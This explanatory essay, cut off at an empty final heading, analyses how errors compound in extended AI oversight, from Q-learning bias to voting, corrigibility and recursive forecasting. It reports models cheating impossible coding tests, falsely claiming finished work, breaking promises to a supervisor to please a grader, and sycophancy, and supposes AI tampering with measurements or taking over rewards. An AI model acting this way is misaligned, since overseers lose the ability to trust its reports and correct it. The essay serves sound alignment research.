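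Suppose the clinic can choose among ten schedules for a week, each of which is really worth 0.8. The model's estimates contain random errors that fall evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, so on average the estimates are right. But the clinic picks the schedule with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most flattering error. In general, if there are m equally good options and their errors fall evenly between −ε and ε, the winner looks better than it is by an average of

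ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.033 for two schedules, 0.082 for ten and 0.098 for a hundred. The winner's error is always biased upward, and it approaches ε, the largest possible error, as the number of options grows.

Each round's overestimate carries over into the next. Suppose that all ten schedules leave the equipment in the same condition. V₁ then values a week at 0.882 on average, when its true value is 0.8. The targets for round two include this figure, and choosing the highest of ten new estimates adds another 0.082. After 52 rounds, the estimate for the year is on average about 4.3 points above the true value of 41.6. The largest value error that the bound allows is 52 × 0.1 = 5.2. Errors that average zero before the choice therefore inflate the estimates by about 82% as much as errors with the worst possible signs would.

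The clinic makes worse decisions when it overrates some options more than others, which happens when it knows some of them better. Suppose it also has a familiar schedule that it knows to be worth 0.85. A single new schedule worth 0.8, estimated with the same random error as before, will look better than the familiar one 25% of the time. With ten such schedules, at least one will look better 94% of the time. A clinic with many untested ideas will therefore usually abandon a good routine for something worse.

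Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this systematic overestimation as a main reason why reinforcement learning with neural networks and similar models often failed in practice. They derived conditions under which it should make learning fail, and their experiments supported the theory. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that overestimates are more likely than underestimates to pass from one estimate to the next. Each new target uses the value of the highest-rated action, which is more likely to be an overrated action than an underrated one. Changing how the data is collected does not solve the problem. For a small decision problem with normally distributed rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) proves a minimum amount of overestimation under every exploration method that tries the actions often enough.

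There are remedies for random errors. If the manager scored each of the ten schedules 100 times and the clinic compared the averages, the winner's average would be only about 0.009 too high. Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose an action and a second set to value it, so an error that made the action look good in the first set does not carry over to its value. Both remedies assume the errors are independent. If two managers both underrate the danger of a worn sterilizer, the second manager's scores will only confirm the first manager's choice.

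### Mistakes that reviewers miss

A similar selection happens when a person reviews a model's work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of AI safety research. Agent N helps people assess whether Agent N+1 is safe, and Agent N+1 then helps assess Agent N+2. The paper argues that this chain could produce convincing but wrong assessments even if none of the agents is secretly working against the plan.

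People who hold this view argue that safety research depends on judgments that have no clear criterion and that people get systematically wrong. One example is deciding what an experiment on a test model built to misbehave shows about a real model. Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss.

Suppose an agent's work contains 100 mistakes, 50 each of two kinds, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. They will find half of all the mistakes. If training then eliminates everything they found, 5 mistakes of the first kind and 45 of the second remain. The work now has half as many mistakes, but if the reviewers went through similar work again, they would find only 18% of its mistakes, so a clean review would be much weaker evidence that the work is right.

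Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would, which reviewers are not used to looking for. An agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully. Once agents also design the measures of success, a flaw in a measure affects all later research that relies on it.

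They also cite evidence that current models produce work that looks better than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. But evaluators caught these cases, so the figures do not measure how many mistakes escape review.

Findings that are each correct can still mislead when someone combines them as if they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the probability of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds, ten independent papers reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless in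 that case, the probability of scheming is about 5%, some fifty times as high.

Splitting the question into parts, as iterated amplification does, only partly helps. Some parts still require difficult judgments, such as how much weight a particular experiment deserves. Whoever combines the answers also has to know which could be wrong for the same reason, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to handle this. They still consider splitting useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

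Scientists have usually coped with errors of judgment because later work exposed them. Physicists once widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, but gave up the idea after experiments and relativity theory contradicted it. An error in a safety assessment might not be discovered until a dangerous system is already in use. This part of the argument concerns the harm an undetected error could do, and it doesn't estimate how many such errors a chain of agents would make.

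### Training against a biased evaluator

Preference training, in which people compare answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices, offers a way to measure how strongly training magnifies a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the paper's idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Sycophancy increases exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. If training pushes only weakly, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough.

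This condition depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, as well as how often. If raters slightly prefer agreement in most comparisons but strongly prefer the correction in a few, the reward can still be higher for correction. If the starting model already corrects the user almost always, training also has little sycophancy to increase.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

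They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic where the reward favored agreement, and less likely where the reward favored correction, as it did on most of these questions. Selection therefore strengthens whichever tendency the evaluator has, good or bad.

The formula describes a single round, but it would apply again if the trained model became the starting point for another round and the reward kept the same bias. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) and each round multiplies those odds by 1.65. The model would agree 29% of the time after one round and 75% after five, even though the evaluator is no more biased than at the start. Unlike the clinic's value errors, which add up from round to round, the odds here multiply.

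More raters would not help if they all had the same bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that prolonged strain at work can affect many raters in the same way, and that checking whether they agree would not reveal it. A majority vote would not remove this bias either. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that training can even spread biases the raters do not have, when those biases tended to come with better answers.

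In these studies, the evaluator's preferences shape the model from outside. A model may also learn to work out what its evaluator wants, which would defeat Clymer's plan. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to increase the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

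A model that optimizes for a good grade and a model that follows its developers' intentions will act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leaders prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

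Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as between users and company leaders, showed much less change. The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task:

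| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests increased the average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

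These results have some limits. The increase in o3 was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests, and the researchers do not know why. The invented documents also made the early version break its promise less often in both conditions, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. All four versions of o3 come from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues did not measure how many of a grader's mistakes a model picks up. They did find that training made the model's behavior depend more on what it had learned about the grader, even when it had also learned that the company's leaders wanted the opposite. In a chain, a model like this would go along with an evaluator's mistake even if it had the information to recognize it.

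### When noise does little harm

Machine learning, however, often works well with very bad labels. Neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits even when the training data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. The random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, so among 21 labels for images of a 7, about three are "7" and about two are each of the other digits. Over many images, this small lead is enough. If human misjudgments worked like these random labels, extended oversight would need only more data.

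Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tested a noisy evaluator in a more practical setting by training agents to operate ordinary desktop software. At the end of each task, another AI model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had succeeded, and this verdict was the only reward. On Linux, the evaluator missed about half of the successes and passed about a quarter of the failures.

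Such an evaluator can still rank agents correctly. Let e₊ be the share of successes that it misses and e₋ the share of failures that it passes. An agent that really succeeds with probability p then receives an average score of

e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋) · p

As long as e₊ and e₋ add up to less than 1 and stay the same, a better agent gets a higher score. With e₊ = 0.5 and e₋ = 0.25, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.40 and one that succeeds 40% of the time scores 0.35. The noise shrinks the difference from 20 percentage points to 5, so training needs more examples but still favors the better agent. Anyone who has estimated the two error rates on separate tasks can also correct for them by subtracting e₋ from each verdict and dividing the result by 1 − e₊ − e₋, which gives the true success rate on average.

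The table shows how often the agents succeeded on a separate benchmark for each operating system, when Sumyk and Kosovan trained one agent per system:

| Benchmark | No further training | Raw verdicts as reward | Corrected verdicts as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Raw verdicts improved the agents by 7.5 percentage points on average, and the correction added another 5.1. The gain from raw verdicts matters more here because it shows that training on a poor evaluator can produce better agents. The gain from the correction is harder to interpret because, for a single operating system, the correction only subtracts one constant from every verdict and divides by another, which barely changes which behavior scores best. Some of the 5.1 points may therefore come from how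 the training algorithm handles rewards of different sizes.

The reassuring argument assumes that the evaluator's error rates do not vary with the agent's behavior. Suppose a third agent succeeds only 20% of the time but usually leaves the screen looking as if the task were done, so the evaluator passes 60% of its failures. Its average score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, well above the 0.40 of the agent that succeeds 60% of the time, so training would favor the worst of the three agents. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the error rates may differ between kinds of task and change as the agent improves, and they suggest estimating them separately for each kind of task.

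This problem can arise because an agent influences which screens its evaluator sees, and the clinic's model influences which weeks its manager has to judge. Random labels on digits cannot cause it, because the network being trained has no influence on which images it sees. Over repeated rounds, even random errors by the manager cause a further difficulty, because each model keeps the particular errors in its own training data and the next backup favors whatever those errors overrate. More data helps with this if the new scores go to the options that the model currently ranks highest, where overestimates collect. It does not help with the systematic errors that Yudkowsky had in mind.

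## The view that errors can be corrected as the horizon grows

Some researchers expect errors in extended oversight to be correctable, much as error-correcting codes keep computers and telephone lines reliable by repairing frequent bit errors before they build up. A round can add errors without lasting harm if something removes them before the next round builds on them. The corrections could come from other copies of the model, which may not share a given mistake, or from later events, which show whether a prediction was right.

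### Voting among copies

Amplification on its own makes a system less reliable, because an amplified answer combines replies from many copies of the system, and a single bad reply can spoil it. If a person combines ten replies that each have a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is almost 10%. After a few more rounds, failure is nearly certain. In 2016 Christiano therefore proposed adding a second procedure, *reliability amplification*, to bring the failure rate back down.

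In the basic version, three copies of the model discuss a question and each proposes an action. All three then vote for every proposal they find acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If the two good copies can recognize each other's proposals as good, they outvote a single bad one, so the system fails only when at least two copies are bad. If each copy is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

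3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two copies can be bad, and the second covers the case where all three are. An error rate of 10% becomes 2.8%, and 1% becomes 0.03%. For small ε, the result is of order ε².

This is enough only if the copies are sufficiently reliable to begin with. Combining ten replies raises the error rate from ε to about 10ε, and a vote among three combined answers gives about 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε². This is below ε only if ε is less than 1/300, or about 0.33%. An initial error rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one round and keeps falling, while an initial rate of 1% rises to 2.6% and keeps rising. Christiano's general argument has the same form. Amplification multiplies the error rate by some fixed factor, and a reduction to order ε² outweighs any fixed factor once ε is small enough.

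It also matters where the vote takes place. With the same thirty copies, the system could vote on each of the ten replies before the person combines them. The error rate would then be about 10 × 3ε² = 30ε², if the person combines the replies without mistakes. This would reduce any starting error rate below about 3.3%, and a rate of 1% would fall to 0.3%.

One of several conditions Christiano named is that good copies must be able to agree on an answer. In ordinary computing, every working processor produces the same result, but a clinic may have many good maintenance plans. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies can't tell the good answers from the bad one, voting can't push the error rate below 1%.

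Agreement is harder when the answer is a plan that takes many weeks. The copy that proposed the winning first step may have reasons for it that the other two don't understand. If the others can't continue the plan, the system depends on that one copy from then on. To solve this, Christiano proposes that the copies work out a shared plan that any of them could take over.

The copies must also have roughly equal abilities. With three copies, the chance that at least one is bad is about 3ε, compared with ε for a single copy. This is harmless if the good copies keep control of the decision. But a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could steer them toward whichever of their two proposals fails in a way they can't foresee, so the vote could increase the risk. Discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent thinking about the question.

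### Questions that most copies get wrong

The formula assumes that a copy's chance of failing is small on every question. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on the proposal that voting increases errors on questions where failure is likely. If copies get a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 64.8% of the time. If each new model learns to reproduce the voted answers at the same rates and its copies vote again, the error rate rises to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% in rounds two to five.

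Christiano's model of failure does not cover this case. He assumes that each copy has a small probability of being bad and is otherwise good on all questions. He treats questions that make most copies fail as a separate problem, *security amplification*. Shah doubted that failures would fit this model, because he expected particular questions to trigger them.

An average error rate can hide the problem. Take a model that errs 2% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 60% of the time on the tenth:

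| Number of votes | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 6.8% |
| 25 | 8.5% |
| Very many | 10% |

Three votes remove nearly all the errors on the easy questions. After that, more votes only make the wrong answers to the hard questions more certain. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern in language models. The accuracy of majority votes did not rise steadily with the number of calls, because the tasks mixed easy and hard questions.

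### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest demonstration of voting. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

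MAKER used a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The model received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, MAKER kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by three votes. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

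1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and no voting, the expected number of wrong moves is about a thousand. With voting at k = 3, the error rate per move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1%. The lead needed for a given level of reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

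This works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same move. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. If its errors had fallen on the same moves in both runs, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about ten repeated errors.

The errors were close to independent mainly because of the task. Each move applies the same simple rule, has only one right answer and requires almost no context. The prompt also contained the complete strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. MAKER further reduced repeated errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

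Even so, the errors were not fully independent. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, although discarding suspicious answers made this less frequent. One move took 18 votes to settle, and in the examples of wrong answers for that move, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

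Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces trade places along a line. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. The table shows how often it solved the puzzle:

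| Pieces in each block | Moves needed | One answer per move | Voting on each move | Voting and looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Nearly the same voting method that had worked for a million moves failed on a task of 195 moves. Length was not the main problem. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 pieces in 96% of runs, but never solved it with 15.

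The last column shows Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. When the answers for a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes on the move using these predictions. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may then detect. In the clinic, each copy would similarly outline the eight weeks after a skipped service. This would help if a copy had learned that worn sterilizers break down but had not used that fact in its first answer. It would not help if all the copies gave the same wrong answer, because the system looks ahead only when answers differ.

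### Voters with the same blind spots

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which suggests letting several models vote. For judging answers, the evidence is less encouraging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, decide which of two answers was better. They summarized how far the judges' errors overlapped with a formula for the effective number of judges:

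n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With ρ = 0.21, ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same sort would never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 5.

Stronger judges made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models from different companies, which were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93%. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer.

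A vote among models can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These tests compare different models, but a chain of oversight would more likely use copies of one model, which share all their training. Voting among one model's samples can still help when their errors occur in different places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from such voting on school mathematics problems. It also cites evidence that the gain shrinks as a model improves through repeated training on its own output, so voting may help less in later rounds.

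Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share. This requires information from outside the group of judges. At the clinic, someone would have to know which weeks the manager and the models all misjudge.

### Systems that help to correct themselves

Christiano has a second reason to expect errors to stay under control, which does not depend on voting. A *corrigible* system helps people notice and fix its mistakes, including mistakes in its own goals. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that such a system will tend to become more corrigible over time. Even if it is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants, it can infer that the overseer would prefer it to be more accurate. If it helps to build a successor, it will try to give the successor the overseer's preferences instead of its own distorted version.

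Christiano compared the usual view of AI alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip leads to a fall. He saw alignment as more like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side leads back to the middle. The same tendency would protect amplification from gradual drift, because the amplified system would keep trying to correct it.

Suppose each round removes a fraction c of the error left by earlier rounds and adds at most ε of new error. Old errors then shrink as they would under a discount factor of 1 − c, but the clinic does not have to give less weight to the end of the year. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, an error that starts at zero never exceeds ε/c = 0.1. Without repair, it could reach 0.52 after 52 rounds.

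The argument holds only if each round's drift is small enough that the system still wants correction. Christiano excluded failures of robustness, in which a model that has learned to be corrigible behaves differently in unfamiliar situations, and left them to other techniques, such as searching for worst-case situations. He also assumed that a system can easily predict when its overseer would object to being misled, and that this gets easier as systems become more capable.

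Wanting to correct errors helps only if someone can find them. For errors that neither the system nor its overseers notice, c is zero, and they add up as before. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied agents in three areas where people already use them for long tasks, and concluded that the main difficulty is that agents cannot recover from mistakes they cannot see. It therefore recommends finding and correcting the first error in a run before other errors build on it.

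*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a related objection with the example of a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. The tests will quickly reveal leaks and poor handling, but not whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To predict that, the builder needs a theory of how storms and wear differ from the tests. According to the post, AI developers will fix the visible flaws in their systems and then run out of evidence before they reach the flaws that matter most, which would appear only once the systems knew more and had thought more about their goals. A helpful AI system could suggest where to look, but it too would mostly be guessing about the new conditions.

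The post accepts the reply that each flaw found still improves the odds, but predicts that the benefit will level off quickly. The disagreement is partly about how different later rounds are from earlier ones. In the clinic, extending the horizon in small steps keeps most new situations close to familiar ones, which supports Christiano's view. But a plan whose harm first appears in week 30 has the kind of flaw that the shipbuilder's tests would miss.

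### Forecasts of forecasts

Real outcomes can correct errors that every copy shares, but only after a long wait. Arun's recursive forecasting proposal, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in April 2026, is meant to keep those outcomes in the training signal without making each forecast wait for them.

The proposal concerns AI systems that care only about rewards they will receive soon after answering. In its example, a fictional model called Requiem makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. In August 2032, users ask it who will win the presidential election on November 7. Requiem's reasoning is polished but turns out to be worse than its short-term record would suggest. During training, its developers could check only forecasts that resolved within about a month. A reward model graded longer-term forecasts immediately, so Requiem learned to write ones that look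 good to a grader.

Recursive forecasting replaces the August question with a chain:

| Date | What the model forecasts | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Its own forecast on September 7 | The September forecast |
| September 7 | Its own forecast on October 7 | The October forecast |
| October 7 | The result of the election | The actual result on November 7 |

Each forecast earns its reward within a month. The October forecast is scored against the election, and each earlier forecast is scored against the next month's forecast. The October model is rewarded for forecasting the election as well as it can, so the September model's best strategy is to predict an honest October forecast, and the same holds for August. The August model should not end up predicting its successors' mistakes, because a successor of similar ability should be able to spot any mistake the August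 model can foresee, and would lose reward by making it.

If all the forecasts are honest, little is lost by going through the intermediate steps. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the September forecast will put a candidate's probability of winning at 70%, and a 40% chance that it will put it at 40%. The best August forecast is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, which is also the candidate's overall probability of winning.

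A comment on *higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests also using the idea in prediction markets about events as distant as 2050, where human forecasters have little incentive to forecast well because the wait is so long.

### The link to temporal-difference learning

The chain closely resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning that updates the value of a situation using the value of the next one:

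V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The arrow means the expression on the right replaces the old value of V(s), and α sets how far each update moves it. In the election example, V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) is the September forecast. The reward r is 0 because the election gives no reward before the result, and γ is 1. If the August forecast was 60%, the September forecast is 50% and α is 0.1, the update lowers the August value to 59%.

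Temporal-difference learning gradually teaches a model to make better predictions. Arun's method is mainly meant to give a model that can already forecast well a reason to do so, and it might therefore work even before the model is trained on it. This requires the model to believe that its developers will apply the scoring they describe. If it suspects that it is in a test with no reward attached, it may go back to writing whatever looks good.

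Recursive forecasting also avoids one source of error in the clinic's chain. A Bellman backup picks the action with the highest estimate, which tends to favor overestimates. A forecaster predicts the next number without choosing among actions, so random errors can cancel.

### A taste for high answers

A forecaster may slightly prefer certain answers, such as optimistic ones. Arun states in a footnote to the post that such a bias grows linearly along the chain under one scoring rule and exponentially under another. Both results follow from a short calculation.

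Let p be the model's forecast, y the next forecast in the chain and q the value that the model expects y to have. The model chooses p to maximize its expected score plus b × p, where b measures how much it likes high answers. The *Brier score* penalizes the squared error, so the reward is −(p − y)². Its expected value is −(p − q)² minus a constant that does not depend on p. The model therefore maximizes

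−(p − q)² + b·p

The slope of this expression is −2(p − q) + b. Setting it to zero gives

p = q + b/2

Each forecast is b/2 higher than the model's actual expectation of the next one. If every model in the chain has the same taste and accounts for its successors having it too, the shifts add up to n × b/2 over n forecasts, until the forecast reaches 100%. For an election with even odds and b = 0.1, the October forecast is 55%, the September forecast 60% and the August forecast 65%.

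The *log score* rewards the model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With another forecast as the target, the expected reward becomes q·ln p + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p). Adding b·p and setting the slope to zero gives

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) + b = 0

which simplifies to

p − q = b·p(1 − p)

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so p is about q/(1 − b). Each step then multiplies the forecast by nearly the same factor, about 1.11 for b = 0.1. This is the exponential growth in the footnote. It can't continue forever, because the shift shrinks again as p approaches 1. The table follows an event whose true probability is 2%, with b = 0.1:

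| Forecasts in the chain | First forecast, Brier score | First forecast, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 17% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 52% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 14% |

For the same b, the log score does less damage than the Brier score, even though its growth is exponential rather than linear. The shift under the log score is at most b/4 per step, since p(1 − p) never exceeds 1/4, while the shift under the Brier score is always b/2 until the forecast reaches 100%. The comparison depends on how the developers scale the two rewards, because a larger reward for accuracy reduces the effect of the same taste.

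### Errors that enter once and errors that enter at every step

Arun distinguishes these growing biases from errors that enter the chain only once. If the October model lacks skill and gives a 60% forecast for the election where a better forecaster would give 50%, the September model only has to predict 60%, and so does the August model. The first forecast is wrong by 10 points however long the chain is. According to Arun, a wish for an optimistic final answer also enters only once. A bias that shifts every forecast relative to the next one, such as the taste for high answers, enters at every step.

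Training directly counters the second kind of error because each shift can be observed. With b = 0.1 under the Brier score, the September forecast will on average be 5 points lower than the August model predicted, and this difference is visible before the election. If forecasts normally move by about 15 points from month to month, the average over 36 separate questions has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 5-point shift is already noticeable. A longer chain lets the bias grow larger but also gives training more comparisons to use. The bias that eventually remains depends on how strong it was at first and how efficiently training removes it.

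These comparisons cannot detect the error that enters once. The August and September forecasts both match the October forecast, even though all three are 10 points too high. Only election results can reveal the problem. Without them, as Arun points out, a model could earn full reward for arbitrary forecasts as long as they agreed with each other.

Real outcomes are a noisy training target, however. An event with a 60% chance either happens or doesn't, so a single outcome differs from the right forecast by 40 or 60 points. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) found that models learned better from prediction-market prices than from final outcomes, and attributed this to the noise. A good intermediate forecast can therefore be a better training target than the outcome. But traders in these markets gain or lose money when the outcome arrives, so the prices are still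 tied to outcomes.

Developers don't need a chain to train forecasts of events that have already happened. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training in which a model is given only news from before a cutoff date and forecasts an outcome that later news has settled. One question with a cutoff of January 15, 2026 was whether the US government would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1. A separate system determined the answer from later articles, without access to the forecast and without judging the model's reasoning. Training ten-year forecasts this way would require a model with no information from the past ten years. Recursive forecasting is more useful for such long questions, although the first final score would still take ten years.

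### When the outcome is not a reliable check

Arun describes several ways that even a chain ending in an outcome can fail. In one, an AI system tampers with the measurement, much as a thief could steal a diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the security camera. A forecast of what the camera will show would then be correct but useless. The measurement can also be a poor stand-in from the start. Suppose developers ask which method will best detect misaligned AI systems, and measure this with test models they have deliberately made to misbehave. The forecaster then has an incentive to recommend whatever works on the test models, even if it would miss real misalignment.

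An AI system could also take control of the rewards. A forecaster that expects this would have an incentive to give whatever forecasts that system will reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will be settled well before such a takeover could happen.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask a forecaster whether their competitors will keep releasing systems cautiously. The forecaster predicts that most will speed up. Each company sees the forecast, decides that waiting is too risky and speeds up. The forecast earns a high score although it helped cause the outcome. The danger grows if the system also acts in the world between forecasts.

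The last problem is especially relevant to extended oversight. Arun warns against using the forecasts as a target for training another system, because a policy trained to maximize the forecast of a good outcome could learn to tamper with whatever decides the outcome. In the clinic, suppose the scheduling system were trained to minimize the forecast of the year's infection count. It could do this by preventing infections, but also by arranging for fewer tests. If the manager used the same forecast only for information, there would be much less pressure to interfere with the count.

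### When approval ends the chain

Many of the judgments that people want to extend to longer horizons have no outcome that would settle them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using a model's later forecast as the training target for its earlier one when no outcome or market price is available. This would allow training on questions such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English education. The later model knows more because it has seen what happened in the meantime. But the method depends on that model's accuracy, as the paper notes, and for such a question no eventual outcome would correct the model's view of what counts as a positive effect.

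If the chain ends in human approval, the forecasts become predictions of what the person will approve. Training still removes biases that enter between one forecast and the next, but the person's misjudgment enters at the end and passes back to every earlier forecast. All the comparisons along the chain can look perfect even when the person's verdict is mistaken, because each forecast correctly predicts that verdict.

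The timing of the approval matters. *RLHS* (2025) considers chatbots that advise customers on purchases. If customers rate the advice immediately, a chatbot can earn high ratings by raising their expectations. *RLHS* proposes simulating what happens after the purchase, such as whether the product has the features the customer needed, and collecting the rating only then. The customer still decides what counts as a good result but no longer has to predict it. But the rating depends on an accurate simulation, and it can still miss harms the customer wouldn't notice afterwards.

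The clinic's manager, who scores every week without closures 0.05 too high, would overrate a full year of such weeks by 2.6 points. A count of breakdowns, canceled appointments and infections at the end of the year could reveal the error. If the manager instead scores the year on overall impression and overlooks the same costs again, the forecasts will match that score and training will not correct the error.

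## The view that the learner's own horizon should stay short

A system that maximizes results over a whole year has a reason to influence everything that counts toward those results, including the manager's final impression. Approval-directed training removes that reason by teaching the agent to maximize only the evaluator's approval of its present action. All the foresight then has to come from the evaluator. Researchers call this training *myopic* because the agent's discount factor is 0.

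Suppose the clinic's manager looks two weeks ahead and rates servicing the sterilizer at 1.7 and skipping the service at 1.5. The agent services the sterilizer because that option has the higher rating. Its reward doesn't depend on how next week turns out.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, which presents Christiano's original proposal, suggests giving the evaluator powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and the benefit of hindsight. An agent can be much smarter than the evaluator if it makes billions of small decisions a second and each one follows what the evaluator would conclude after thinking about it in depth. In practice, a model has to predict most of the evaluator's ratings.

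### Small errors in rewards and in ratings

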